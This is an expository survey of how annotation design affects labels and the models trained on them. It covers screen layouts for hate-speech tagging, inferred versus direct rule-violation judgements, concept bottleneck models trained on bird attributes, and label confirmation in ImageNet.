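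Kern and colleagues scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive labels and its accuracy on negative labels. A model that always predicts the negative label scores 0.5. On test labels pooled from all five versions, the one-screen model scored 0.772 for offensive language, and the other four scored between 0.792 and 0.802. For hate speech, scores ranged from 0.681 for two screens with offence first to 0.704 for two screens with hate first. Each model's score is an average over ten training runs.

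The gaps are narrower on ROC-AUC, which measures the chance that a model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, regardless of the cut-off used to classify them. For hate speech, the five models ranged only from 0.794 to 0.806, and the one-screen model came first, although it was fourth in balanced accuracy. Some of the difference between the models therefore comes from their cut-offs, which a developer can adjust after training, and less of it from how they rank the tweets.

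Kern and colleagues also tested every model on each version's labels separately. Models did not do best on labels from the layout they were trained on, as would be expected if each layout had given annotators a different concept of hate speech. The one-screen model was the weakest for offensive language on every set of test labels, including the one-screen labels. The choice of test labels affected ROC-AUC more than the choice of training labels. For example, models for offensive language scored worse on labels from the two-round version that asked about hate first than on labels from the one that asked about offence first. A developer who compared two models tested on different layouts could mistake the effect of the test labels for a difference between the models.

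The models' predictions about hate speech also agreed with one another more than the labels did. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was between 0.48 and 0.60 for the majority labels from different versions and between 0.75 and 0.84 for the models' predictions. Training probably averaged out much of the disagreement between individual annotators. The label figures are hard to interpret because nobody repeated a version with new annotators to measure how much two groups of three people would differ on the same layout. An appendix repeats the experiment with an older type of network, but two columns of its results table are identical to BERT's ROC-AUC scores, so the table is not reliable confirmation.

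None of this shows which layout is right. The test labels are pooled from all five versions, so a model scores well by matching their average, which isn't a correct answer. Kern and colleagues don't recommend any of the five, but advise designers to collect labels with several layouts and document them. Using several layouts prevents any one of them from determining the whole dataset's bias, but doesn't remove bias that the layouts share.

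### The order of the items

In the two-round versions, annotators applied each label less often when its question came second. The share of hate speech labels fell from 33.5% to 31.8%, and the share of offensive labels fell from 59.0% to 54.4%. Kern and colleagues suspected that fatigue was the cause but had not tested this.

*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation that includes the 2022 experiment, also reports a follow-up in which annotators became less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive the more tweets they had already labelled. The effect was statistically significant but small. It could mean either that tired annotators chose the answer that takes the least thought, or that tweets seemed milder to people who had just read many offensive ones.

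The preceding items can affect how an annotator labels the next one, as can the number of items. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective each text was. One noticed a tendency to score a text lower after several highly subjective texts than after objective ones. One person's remark is thin evidence, but the paper cites similar effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech.

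If each annotator sees the items in a different random order, position affects every item's average about equally. Suppose the chance that an equally doubtful tweet is labelled "hateful" falls steadily from 30% at the start of a session to 26% at the end. In a fixed order, the last tweet's rate will be four percentage points lower than the first's, however many people label it. In random orders, every tweet will average about 28%. Random order can also reduce agreement, as it did with the Estonian texts, because annotators see the same text among different ones. A fixed order would avoid this only by giving everyone the same bias.

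### A short skirt and a broken dress code

The choice between two logically equivalent wordings of a question can matter. Someone who wants a model to enforce a rule might ask annotators which forbidden features an item has and let a program work out whether the item breaks the rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared this method with asking annotators directly whether the item breaks the rule.

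The researchers wrote four rules, each forbidding three features. The dress code banned clothes that exposed a lot of skin, clothes with text or images on them, and short shorts or skirts. The school meal rule banned meals that were high in sugar, contained a significant amount of fried food or lacked a full serving of fruit and vegetables. The apartment building rule banned dogs that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. The discussion forum rule banned threats, obscene language and negative comments about characteristics such as race or religion.

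Each rule had 2,000 photographs or comments. One group of crowd workers answered yes or no for each of the three features without seeing the rule. If a worker said yes to any of them, the researchers recorded a violation. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified the answer. Twenty people from each group labelled each item.

The labels from workers who had only identified features showed more violations under all four rules. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and forum comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. People who had seen the rule also answered yes less often for eleven of the twelve features.

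A photograph of someone in a skirt and a sleeveless top with a small logo shows how the gap can grow. Suppose 20% of people see high skin exposure, 20% count the logo as a graphic and 20% call the skirt short, with each answer independent of the others. The share who say yes to at least one feature is

$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$$

Nearly half the workers (1 − 0.8³, or about 49%) therefore record a violation, although four in five reject each of the three charges. People who saw the rule and applied it mechanically to the same perceptions would also reach 49%, so the arithmetic alone produces no gap between the two groups. But if seeing the rule lowers the share who accept each charge from 20% to 15%, the overall share falls by about ten points, to 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%.

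Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. A wrong answer about a skirt's length merely misdescribes a photograph, whereas a wrong answer about the dress code could get somebody into trouble. If a false accusation costs $c_{\text{false}}$ and a missed violation costs $c_{\text{miss}}$, a person who wants to keep the expected cost low should report a violation only when its probability $p$ satisfies

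$$p > \frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a false accusation is as bad as a missed violation, the threshold for reporting a violation is 50% certainty. If a false accusation is twice as bad, the threshold rises to 67%. A labeller who is 60% sure that the skirt counts as short would then say that it is short but doesn't break the rule, without contradicting themselves. The experiment didn't measure how labellers weighed these errors, so this remains a hypothesis.

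The team tested some other explanations. People who know about the rule might simply picture an office instead of a night out, so a third group answered the feature questions with that context but no rule. Their labels still differed from those of the people who judged violations. In smaller samples, neither the order of the violation and feature questions nor asking about compliance instead of violation made a significant difference.

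The team didn't randomly assign individuals to the groups, so the causal evidence is weaker than in the experiment on tweets. It released batches of work for each version one after another and blocked people who had done one version from doing another with the same items. It also paid slightly more for the violation task, which took longer. The gap remained after the team controlled for age and gender, which it knew for only some of the workers. The gap was in the same direction for all four rules, so chance differences in who was recruited are unlikely to explain it. But the pay also differed for all four, so this consistency doesn't rule out an effect of pay.

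The evidence is also weakest for forum comments, the setting closest to content moderation. The team tested each item separately and found a significant difference between the two groups for 37.8% of meals but only 3.5% of comments, and at the threshold it used, up to 5% of items could differ by chance. The average gap across all comments was still significant, but the item-by-item tests don't strengthen that evidence. The researchers chose items in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present, and a typical forum would contain more comments that plainly break no rule.

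### Models that accuse too often

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them on new items labelled by people who had seen the rule. Models trained on inferred violations were less accurate for all four rules and flagged more innocent items. Training on inferred violations reduced accuracy about as much as randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. Unlike the errors from random corruption, these errors mostly went against the person being judged.

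For forum comments, switching to direct violation labels improved a small language model's accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing the model with a larger one improved accuracy by 2.1%. Results for comments varied a good deal between training runs, and some comparisons were not statistically significant.

The test favours the models trained on direct judgements, because it uses the same kind of label. Kern and colleagues scored their models on every version's labels and found that models did no better when the test labels came from the version they were trained on, but Balagopalan and colleagues report only the scores against direct judgements. They argue that a system meant to replace human decisions about violations should reproduce those decisions. On that view, inferred labels are invalid even when annotators agree about every feature. A lawmaker who wanted the rule applied literally might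 instead blame the people who let borderline skirts pass. Balagopalan and colleagues accept that it's an open question whether people should settle the facts first or judge first and then give reasons. They point out that juries usually deliver a verdict without reporting their findings of fact.

### Whose standard the annotator applies

Whether a disagreement counts as an error depends on what the designer wanted from the annotators. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two aims. Descriptive annotation asks people for their own views, as a survey does. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply someone else's written standard. A researcher studying how opinions about hate speech vary needs descriptive labels, while a company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones.

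Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for questions that ask whether a feature is present. They would call both of Röttger's kinds descriptive, since a question about whether a post is hateful doesn't ask whether it breaks a rule.

Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with detailed guidelines. The third group answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition.

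| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa extends the correction for chance agreement to more than two annotators. The less common answer made up about 17% to 21% of labels in every group, based on a calculation from the published figures, so a different mix of answers doesn't explain the difference in kappa. People given the formal question with only a short definition agreed no better than those who gave their own opinions, and the two groups tended to disagree about the same posts. The guidelines produced the higher agreement, but the experiment didn't test whether they also made the labels more valid.

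Suppose a post mocks a politician's religion, and the guidelines say that mockery of public figures isn't hate speech. An annotator who labels the post hateful is correct if the designer asked for a personal view, but wrong if the designer asked for the policy to be applied. If annotators are applying the policy and the guidelines don't mention public figures, a disagreement shows the designer where to improve them. Mistakes are much harder to find when annotators give personal views, because a misclick looks the same as an unusual opinion, and low agreement may mean only that the question is controversial. A majority vote would also hide the minority view that the designer set out to record.

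Whether the aim is to collect personal views or to apply a policy, the answer shouldn't depend on the number of screens. Some of the layouts must therefore have introduced error, unless people form their view only when they are asked the question. Kern and colleagues leave room for that possibility. If it is right, the designer of the screen has helped to define the concept. The gap between inferred and direct violations is easier to settle, because a policy can state whether doubtful cases count as violations.

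Guidelines might also reduce the effect of layout by leaving annotators less to decide. The tweets in both experiments came from the same collection, but Kern and colleagues gave everyone only short definitions with a few examples, so their results don't show how the five layouts would compare under a detailed policy.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) extends the prescriptive approach by having annotators record both a label for each item and the guideline they applied. A designer who rewrites a guideline can find the labels that depended on it, as with the named groups in structured labelling. The record could also show when two people chose the same label for incompatible reasons, which cannot be detected by measuring agreement on the labels.

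A designer who wants personal views can go further and prompt people to draw on their own lives. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 participants described relevant experiences before rating the harm in a set of scenarios, and 44 others rated them without this step. The first group gave higher average harm ratings, 3.12 against 2.78. Their ratings of the same scenario also varied more, with an entropy (a measure of how unpredictable a label is) of 2.05 bits against 1.88. Part of that difference may come from the number of ratings per scenario, about 20 in the first group and 15 in the second, because entropy tends to be slightly higher when more people rate each item. The preparation also lengthened the median session from 43.8 to 51.4 minutes. Someone surveying beliefs might value the extra variety as information that an ordinary screen doesn't collect, but for someone enforcing a policy,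 the preparation would mean longer sessions and less consistent labels.

### One long list or several short ones

Moderators often need to know what kind of harmful claim a post makes, and there can be dozens of labels to choose from. Stureborg, Dhingra and Yang (2023), in *Interface Design for Crowdsourcing Hierarchical Multi-Label Text Annotations*, studied this problem with passages from anti-vaccination websites. Their labels form a hierarchy of five broad concerns and 19 narrower ones. For example, the broad concern "Untrustworthy actors" includes the narrower "Profit motives".

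In a single-pass design, one worker reads a passage and considers every label, while in a multi-pass design, several workers read the same passage and each considers a few of the labels. In a hierarchical multi-pass design, workers answer questions about broad concerns first, and questions about narrower ones follow only where a worker said yes. This avoids many pointless questions, but if the first worker overlooks a broad concern, nobody checks for the narrower ones under it.

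Stureborg and colleagues spent the same total on each of six designs and collected three answers for every combination of 200 passages and 24 labels. They compared the answers with labels that the three of them had agreed on through discussion or, if they still disagreed, settled by majority vote. Precision (*P*) is the share of the workers' positive labels that were right, and recall (*R*) is the share of the actual positives that the workers found. The F1 score combines the two as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only when both are high. The team calculated each measure per label and then averaged the results.

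| Design | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hierarchical multi-pass | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Single pass, labels shown as a hierarchy | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Multi-pass, related labels together | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Multi-pass, one branch of the hierarchy per worker | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Single pass, flat list | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Multi-pass, labels grouped at random | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.34 |

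These scores are for individual answers. When two of the three workers had to agree on a label, the designs' scores were closer, and the single pass with a visible hierarchy did best, with an F1 of 0.70. Asking in several passes is therefore more useful to someone who needs good individual answers, perhaps to study how opinions vary. When one answer per passage is enough, a majority vote recovers much of the quality, and a single pass is simpler to run.

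Workers chose 1.5 labels per passage in the multi-pass designs and 0.9 in the single-pass ones. This matches the five-layout experiment, in which annotators ticked the fewest boxes when all the options were on one screen. People may overlook labels that apply when the list is long, and may pick a wrong label from a short list because they expect one to fit. The precision and recall figures suggest that both happen, since workers given shorter lists found more of the true labels but also added more false ones.

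Filtering by asking about broad concerns first seems to reduce false positives. In the ordinary multi-pass design, which grouped related labels together, only 3% of the possible labels on a worker's screen were correct. Filtering raised this to 13%. On passages that went through both designs, it also raised the F1 score for the narrower labels from 0.50 to 0.57, almost entirely through better precision. The two designs showed workers the same questions but differed in how often "yes" was the right answer.

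The comparisons suggest that the design affected the results, but they do not firmly establish it. Stureborg and colleagues launched the six versions one after another instead of assigning workers at random. Only seven people completed the single-pass version with a visible hierarchy, compared with 41 for the multi-pass version that kept related labels together, so a few unusually good workers could account for much of the single-pass version's score. Comparing answers with reference labels tests validity better than measuring agreement does, but the three researchers had initially disagreed on 45% of the passages. Stureborg and colleagues trained no model, so it is unknown how a higher F1 score would affect a misinformation detector.

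### Changing the layout for a language model

Kern and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody yet knew whether language models were sensitive to the structure of a labelling task. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) tested seven language models as annotators of tweets, changing the design of the task while keeping the tweets and each model the same. The design changed the models' labels too, including those of larger models, but the size and sometimes the direction of the change differed between models. A correction developed for one model could therefore make another model's labels worse.

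Repeating the question doesn't reveal this problem, because a language model may consistently give one label on one layout and a different label on another. Filtering out answers that the model marks as uncertain doesn't solve it either, because the models' confidence also depended on the layout. All seven models reported lower confidence when they received six tweets at once instead of one.

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* recommends that researchers who want to estimate how common something is first label the same items under more than one design. The advice applies equally to human annotators. A researcher who used only the one-screen version of Kern and colleagues' interface would report that 27% of the labels in the sample were hate speech, while one who asked about hate in a separate first round would report 34%. Reporting both would at least show readers that the estimate depends on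 the layout, though not how much a third layout would change it.

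## Labelling the attributes of birds for concept-based models

Like the method that inferred rule violations from answers about separate features, a concept bottleneck model bases its verdict on features, but its designers do this so that a person can check the steps. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network with two parts. The first predicts named attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, from an image. The second predicts the class from those attributes alone. Researchers in this field call the attributes "concepts", a different sense of the word from an annotator's idea of a class.

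If the network predicts the wrong species because it misidentified a brown wing as black, a user who sees the mistake can correct that entry, and the second part recalculates the species. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on knee X-rays, where the network predicts arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3. Replacing two of the ten attributes with the recorded values cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

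In one version, developers train both parts together to reduce a combined penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{attribute } j}$$

The weight λ determines how closely the attribute scores must match the labels. Only those labels make the unit called "yellow belly" represent yellow bellies. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 on the X-rays, the scores matched the attributes so poorly that replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error.

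The jointly trained model misidentified the species in 19.9% of bird photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Models whose parts were trained separately were wrong about 24% of the time. Users therefore give up some accuracy for attributes they can inspect, which makes the quality of the attribute labels more important.

### Twenty-eight questions about each bird

The bird labels come from *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues. The dataset contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, crowd workers answered 28 questions about the bird's colours, patterns and shapes by ticking options from a fixed list. The question about belly colour, for example, had 15 options. The questions had 312 options in total, based on an online tool for identifying birds. Workers also marked whether they were guessing, probably right or definitely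 right, and could record that a part wasn't visible.

Each answer came from one worker who wasn't a bird expert. Some workers called a species' belly red, while others called it rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues dealt with this noise by taking a majority vote within each species. If workers ticked "black wing" for more than half the crows, every crow received that label. The researchers then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had after the vote, leaving 112 of the 312.

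After the majority vote, every photograph of a species has the same attribute labels, whether or not they describe that photograph. The vote can also erase a property that most workers noticed. If 45% of workers tick "red belly" and 40% tick "rufous belly", neither option gets a majority, and the species is labelled as having neither.

### A belly behind a branch

Suppose a dataset has 60 photographs of a yellow-bellied species. Workers tick "yellow belly" for 40 of them and other colours for eight, and a branch hides the belly in the remaining 12. Because workers ticked yellow for 67% of the photographs, all 60 receive the label "yellow belly", including the 12 in which the belly is hidden.

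If the network relied only on what it could see of the belly, it might give yellow a probability of 0.1 in those 12 photographs, roughly how common yellow bellies are in the collection. The penalty would be about 2.3 per photograph. If the network instead recognised the species from its head and gave yellow a probability of 0.99, the penalty would be 0.01. Training therefore pushes the network to predict the colour of a belly it can't see. This shortcut also works when the belly is in full view.

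Majority voting can also train the network to ignore a visible attribute. If only the males of a species have black throats, and 24 of its 60 photographs show males, the label for "black throat" is "no" in all 60. Training then penalizes the network for detecting the black throats in those 24.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the species labels with the workers' original answers. They agreed for about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs, and for about 84% when the researchers kept only answers marked "definitely". In 64% to 65% of the disagreements, a worker saw an attribute that was absent from the species label, like the black throat. In the rest, the species label included an attribute that the worker did not see, like the hidden belly.

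Saralajew and colleagues argue that a network following the evidence in each photograph would match the species labels only about 82% of the time. On that view, the 97% attribute accuracy that Koh and colleagues report must come largely from recognising species. But a worker's answer can differ from the evidence in the photograph. If the species labels were always right and workers got 18% of their answers wrong, those answers would also match the labels 82% of the time, and a network that detected the attributes better than the workers could match them more often.

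A test of where the network finds its evidence is more convincing. Saralajew and colleagues built a network that scores each attribute from one small patch of the image, then checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay near the right part of the bird. With species labels, the patch was near the right part for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes, because the network often used the head to predict the body. With the workers' labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% and 46%. The network's design was the same both times, so the change in labels probably caused the difference. The test covers only attributes that were present and that the network had predicted.

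They also tested a concept embedding model, a more flexible variant of the bottleneck model that represents each attribute by a list of numbers as well as a score. Blurring the relevant part of the bird lowered the attribute's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random area lowered it by half as much. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user who looked at the attribute scores would often find no explanation for the change.

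### Why anyone would use species labels

A majority vote removes most careless errors when they are independent, as with the lion pages judged one at a time. It works for wing colour when all members of a species look alike. Koh and colleagues consider this mostly true for these birds, except where parts are hidden or birds differ by age or sex.

Species labels also lead to better species predictions. In tests by Saralajew and colleagues, a standard bottleneck model predicted the right species 72.6% of the time after training on species labels and 58.2% after training on labels for each photograph. This comparison is fair because both models predicted the same species. The models' attribute accuracies, 94.8% and 80.2%, aren't directly comparable because each was scored against its own kind of label.

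The workers' answers contain limited information about species. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on those answers without any images, and the best one named the right species 37.5% of the time. The species labels make the task much easier because each species has its own combination of attributes. A network can recognise the species first, fill in the attributes that belong to it, and then predict the species from those attributes. The attributes would then explain very little, even though the network would predict them with excellent accuracy.

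When a bird's belly is hidden in a photograph, a birdwatcher who recognises the species by its head can still label it "yellow belly". That label is correct if it means "belongs to a yellow-bellied species", but wrong if it means "a yellow belly is visible in this photograph". The first meaning may be enough for a user who wants only the species, but someone correcting the network after looking at the photograph needs the second.

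As a compromise, a developer could use the dataset's visibility records to apply the species vote only to visible parts and leave hidden parts out of the penalty. Training would then no longer directly reward guesses about hidden bellies, although the males' black throats would still have the wrong label. Koh and colleagues used the visibility records only when testing corrections. Their appendix describes a simulated expert who entered "absent" for every attribute of a hidden part. The belly behind the branch was therefore labelled yellow during training but treated as having no colour during testing.

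### Corrections from people who aren't sure

Koh and colleagues' simulated expert was always correct and certain. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the person correcting the network is unsure. The original certainty marks were of limited use for this because they didn't give probabilities, and a worker who ticked a beak shape and marked "probably" might have been hesitating between two shapes or among all of them.

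The team therefore built an interface called UElic. It shows a photograph, a question and the possible answers. The annotator selects the plausible answers and drags a bar for each to show how likely it is. Someone who can rule out a rounded beak but can't choose between two other shapes might give those shapes 70% and 30%. Labels that use probabilities instead of yes or no are called soft labels. The team recruited 89 people, who each answered all 28 questions about two photographs, giving 4,984 sets of probabilities.

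Most annotators gave reasonably accurate probabilities, but a few gave very poor ones. On average, annotators set small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. Collins and colleagues suggest that people saved effort by selecting only a few options and rounding near-certainty up to 100. The researchers judged accuracy against the averaged labels for the species, so an annotator who correctly described an unusual bird could count as wrong. They acknowledge that these averages aren't definitive.

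Models trained on labels that expressed no uncertainty performed poorly when corrections were uncertain. In simulations, even a little uncertainty greatly reduced the benefit of correcting attributes. With the original bird labels, the result depended heavily on the number the researchers assigned to "probably".

When the second part of the network has learned from labels of 0 and 1, it can treat a user's uncertain answer as stronger evidence than the user meant. Suppose two species differ only in belly colour, and the network has learned to calculate their score difference as 8 × (yellow − white). A user who is 60% sure the belly is yellow enters 0.6 for yellow and 0.4 for white. The difference is 1.6, which the network converts to an 83% chance of the yellow-bellied species. The right answer is about 60%, because the species is almost certain once the colour is known.

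An honest correction can also remove useful information. If the belly is hidden, a user might spread the probability evenly over all 15 colours, giving each about 7%. That would replace the network's estimate of 95% for yellow, which it may have correctly inferred from the bird's head. A system could avoid this by combining the user's probabilities with its own estimate. Collins and colleagues recommend research on models that learn when to trust a correction.

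Training on soft labels made the models more robust, although too much uncertainty in training harmed them. Soft-label training didn't solve the problem with the new labels from UElic, and some corrections still turned a right answer into a wrong one. Soft labels averaged over a whole species worked much better as corrections than one person's answers about one photograph. This seems to support averaging labels by species, but a correction taken from the species average also reveals part of the answer.

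### Deliberately adding wrong labels

In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of wrong attribute labels by deliberately adding errors. They report that mislabelling reduced performance by as much as 25%. In one experiment on the bird data, they flipped 10% of the labels that workers had marked with the highest certainty, 20% of those at the next level, and so on down to the lowest.

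They compared the usual loss function with their own, Concept Preference Optimization (CPO). CPO draws an attribute value from the network's current predictions and treats the dataset's label as better than that value, without assuming that the label is correct. If the two match, the network doesn't change. The table shows species accuracy and the ROC-AUC for attributes, without and with the added errors.

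| Model and loss | Species accuracy, no added errors | Species accuracy, added errors | Attribute AUC, no added errors | Attribute AUC, added errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bottleneck, usual loss | 75.3% | 73.3% | 0.937 | 0.876 |
| Bottleneck, CPO | 80.0% | 79.3% | 0.952 | 0.913 |
| Embedding, usual loss | 80.0% | 70.4% | 0.946 | 0.831 |
| Embedding, CPO | 80.7% | 75.7% | 0.931 | 0.846 |

With the usual loss, the bottleneck model's species accuracy fell by only two percentage points, less than the variation between its training runs, while its attribute scores became clearly worse. The species labels were still correct, and joint training could probably pass information about species through the damaged attributes. A developer who monitored only species accuracy could miss the decline in attribute scores.

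CPO helped in these tests, but Penaloza and colleagues only partly explain why. If the network gives a label probability *p*, CPO on average multiplies the usual training update by 1 − *p*. The update is halved when *p* is 0.5 but shrinks by only a tenth when *p* is 0.1. A wrong label to which the network gives a low probability therefore has almost its full effect, while updates from labels with a probability near 1 nearly disappear.

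The added errors are also random, whereas the label that wrongly marks the males' black throats as absent is the same for every photograph of the species. Resistance to random flips is therefore not evidence of resistance to that error.

Accurate attribute scores don't guarantee useful corrections either. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models with high attribute accuracy could still base a score on mixed internal evidence. Models with better-organised evidence responded more to corrections, though the experiments don't prove that the organisation caused the stronger response.

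### Paying for attributes

Describing the birds took 28 questions per photograph, or about 330,000 answers for the whole collection, whereas an ordinary classifier needs only the species name. Soft labels take even longer to collect. The extra work can reduce the number of images needed. On the knee X-rays, a bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the data performed as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it, but Koh and colleagues found no such reduction for the birds.

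The X-ray labels also hide missing observations. Radiologists recorded most of the attributes only for patients who had reached a certain grade of arthritis in at least one knee. For everyone else, the researchers entered zero, the same value used when an attribute was absent. A user inspecting the attributes can't tell whether one was absent or never checked unless the interface keeps a separate value for "unknown".

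People can correct a concept-based model without being able to do its whole task. Someone who can't tell two sparrows apart may still see that a wing is brown. But they can correct only the attributes that the designer included. The bird annotators had to use the options provided, whereas annotators who sorted web pages could create a new group for an odd page. In the UElic labels, people also overlooked some options, rarely choosing "buff", a pale yellowish brown, even when it fitted. Dropping attributes found in fewer than ten species narrowed the list further and may have removed some of the most useful ones, since a mark found in only one species identifies that species.

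## Confirming labels that a machine suggests

The workers who labelled ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, saw the name of one class at a time and marked the pictures that contained it. Unlike the annotators who described birds, who could see the other colours on the list, they saw no alternatives. Confirming a label is usually quicker than choosing one, but the result depends heavily on the source of the proposed label. ImageNet's proposals came from search engines, and language models now supply them for some text datasets.

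### A monitor on a desk

ImageNet became the standard test of image recognition through a yearly competition that began in 2010 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) explains how the pictures got their labels. ImageNet's builders took class names from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, and entered them into several search engines, sometimes adding the broader class, as in "whippet dog". Every picture that came back already had a proposed label, the class in the query. Crowd workers then saw a grid of these pictures with a description of the class, and selected every picture that contained such an object, regardless of what else was in it. A picture entered the collection if a large enough majority selected it.

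One ImageNet photograph, labelled "monitor", shows a desk with a monitor, a keyboard, a mouse and a lamp. If a search for "monitor" found the picture, the workers looked for a monitor, saw one and selected the picture. If a search for "desk" had found it, they could have selected it just as readily, and the label would be "desk". The label therefore depends on the search query, even though every worker would have answered truthfully in both cases and they might all have agreed.

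Top-1 accuracy, the usual measure of success on ImageNet, counts a model as right only if its most probable class is the recorded label. Suppose a picture shows a desk, a monitor and a keyboard, and its recorded label is "monitor". A model that gives "desk" a probability of 0.4, "monitor" 0.35 and "keyboard" 0.25 has recognised all three objects, but its answer counts as wrong. In training, its cross-entropy loss on this picture would be about 1.05, against 0.01 for a model that gave "monitor" 0.99. Training on a single label therefore rewards a model for guessing which class the annotators were asked to confirm, whereas soft labels could divide the probability among all three.

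*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) reports signs that models had learned to do this. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also contain a monitor and a keyboard. A model that knew every valid label for these pictures and picked one at random would match the recorded label 29.9% of the time. Two of the strongest models then available matched it 71.1% of the time.

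Models seem to favour ImageNet's label even when it does not name the most prominent object. Tsipras and colleagues asked annotators to name the main object in 2,156 pictures that contained several. In 650 of them, the majority chose something other than ImageNet's label, yet models still predicted that label much more often than they would by choosing among the objects at random. For example, people tend to name the military uniform below a pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet, while models name the helmet. The more innocent explanation, that the recorded label usually names the most prominent object and models learn to prefer that object, therefore seems incomplete.

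### Saying yes to ten kinds of dog

Workers often accept labels other than ImageNet's own, and pictures with several objects explain only part of this. Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 pictures from ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 pictures on which researchers usually test their models. For each picture, they combined the original label with predictions from ten models, which gave about 14 possible labels. They then asked workers about each label separately, using the same kind of question as in ImageNet's original labelling. More than a fifth of the pictures contained objects from at least two classes. For nearly 40% of the pictures, workers selected another label at least as often as ImageNet's own.

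Even when people saw only one object, as a group they often accepted as many as ten classes for it. Someone who is asked about one breed of terrier and sees a terrier has little reason to say no, especially if they don't know that ImageNet has 23 other terrier classes.

The researchers then showed new workers the most popular labels side by side and asked them to choose one for each object. These workers chose far fewer labels for the main object. Some of that drop comes from allowing only one label per object, so the drop overstates the benefit of seeing the alternatives. The label they chose for the main object matched ImageNet's in about 80% of pictures.

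If workers accept pictures that almost match the suggested label, the search engine's mistakes stay in the dataset. Suppose 90% of the pictures found for one terrier breed are right and the other 10% show a similar breed. If workers accept 95% of the right pictures and 80% of the wrong ones, the share of wrong pictures falls only from 10% to 8.6%. If they accepted 5% of the wrong ones instead, the share would fall to 0.6%.

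### How many workers have to say yes

The builders also had to decide how large a majority was enough. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of this choice in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by collecting new pictures and repeating the original procedure. At least ten workers judged each picture. The researchers then built three test sets of 10,000 pictures from the same pool and removed wrong labels by hand.

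| How the researchers chose the pictures | Average share of workers who selected a picture | Change in models' average top-1 accuracy from the original test |
|---|---:|---:|
| To match the shares measured in the original set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected them | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The labels were correct in all three sets, but the models' average accuracy varied by about 14 points between sets, roughly the same as the spread across nearly all the convolutional neural networks in the study. Pictures that more workers select are also easier for models, perhaps because the object is larger or in a more ordinary pose, though Recht and colleagues didn't establish why. The models ranked almost the same on the original set and the matched one.

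*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that a small group of workers gives an imprecise measure of the share of all workers who would select a picture. If 60% of all workers would select a picture, there is still a 17% chance that at least eight out of ten will. Suppose the pool holds four such pictures for every one that 80% of workers would select. About half of the pictures with eight or more votes will then be the harder, 60% kind. A new set can therefore match the original's measured shares and still be harder. This weakens the 11.8-point drop as evidence that models cope badly with new pictures, because that interpretation assumed the first new set was as hard as the original. It does not weaken the comparison between the three new sets, which came from the same pool.

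### Relabelling the pictures

Later teams allowed several labels per picture instead of one. Beyer and colleagues used six models to propose labels and showed workers up to eight at once, and the workers answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to each. Five workers judged each picture that the team sent for review, and the team combined their answers using a statistical method that accounted for each worker's error rate. A model's top answer counts as correct if it matches any accepted label. By this standard, some models' predictions were already more accurate than the original ImageNet labels.

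Workers still couldn't choose a class outside the proposed ones. The team also kept the original label without review for the pictures where all the models agreed with it, about half of the total. Any mistake the models had learned from ImageNet could remain in those labels.

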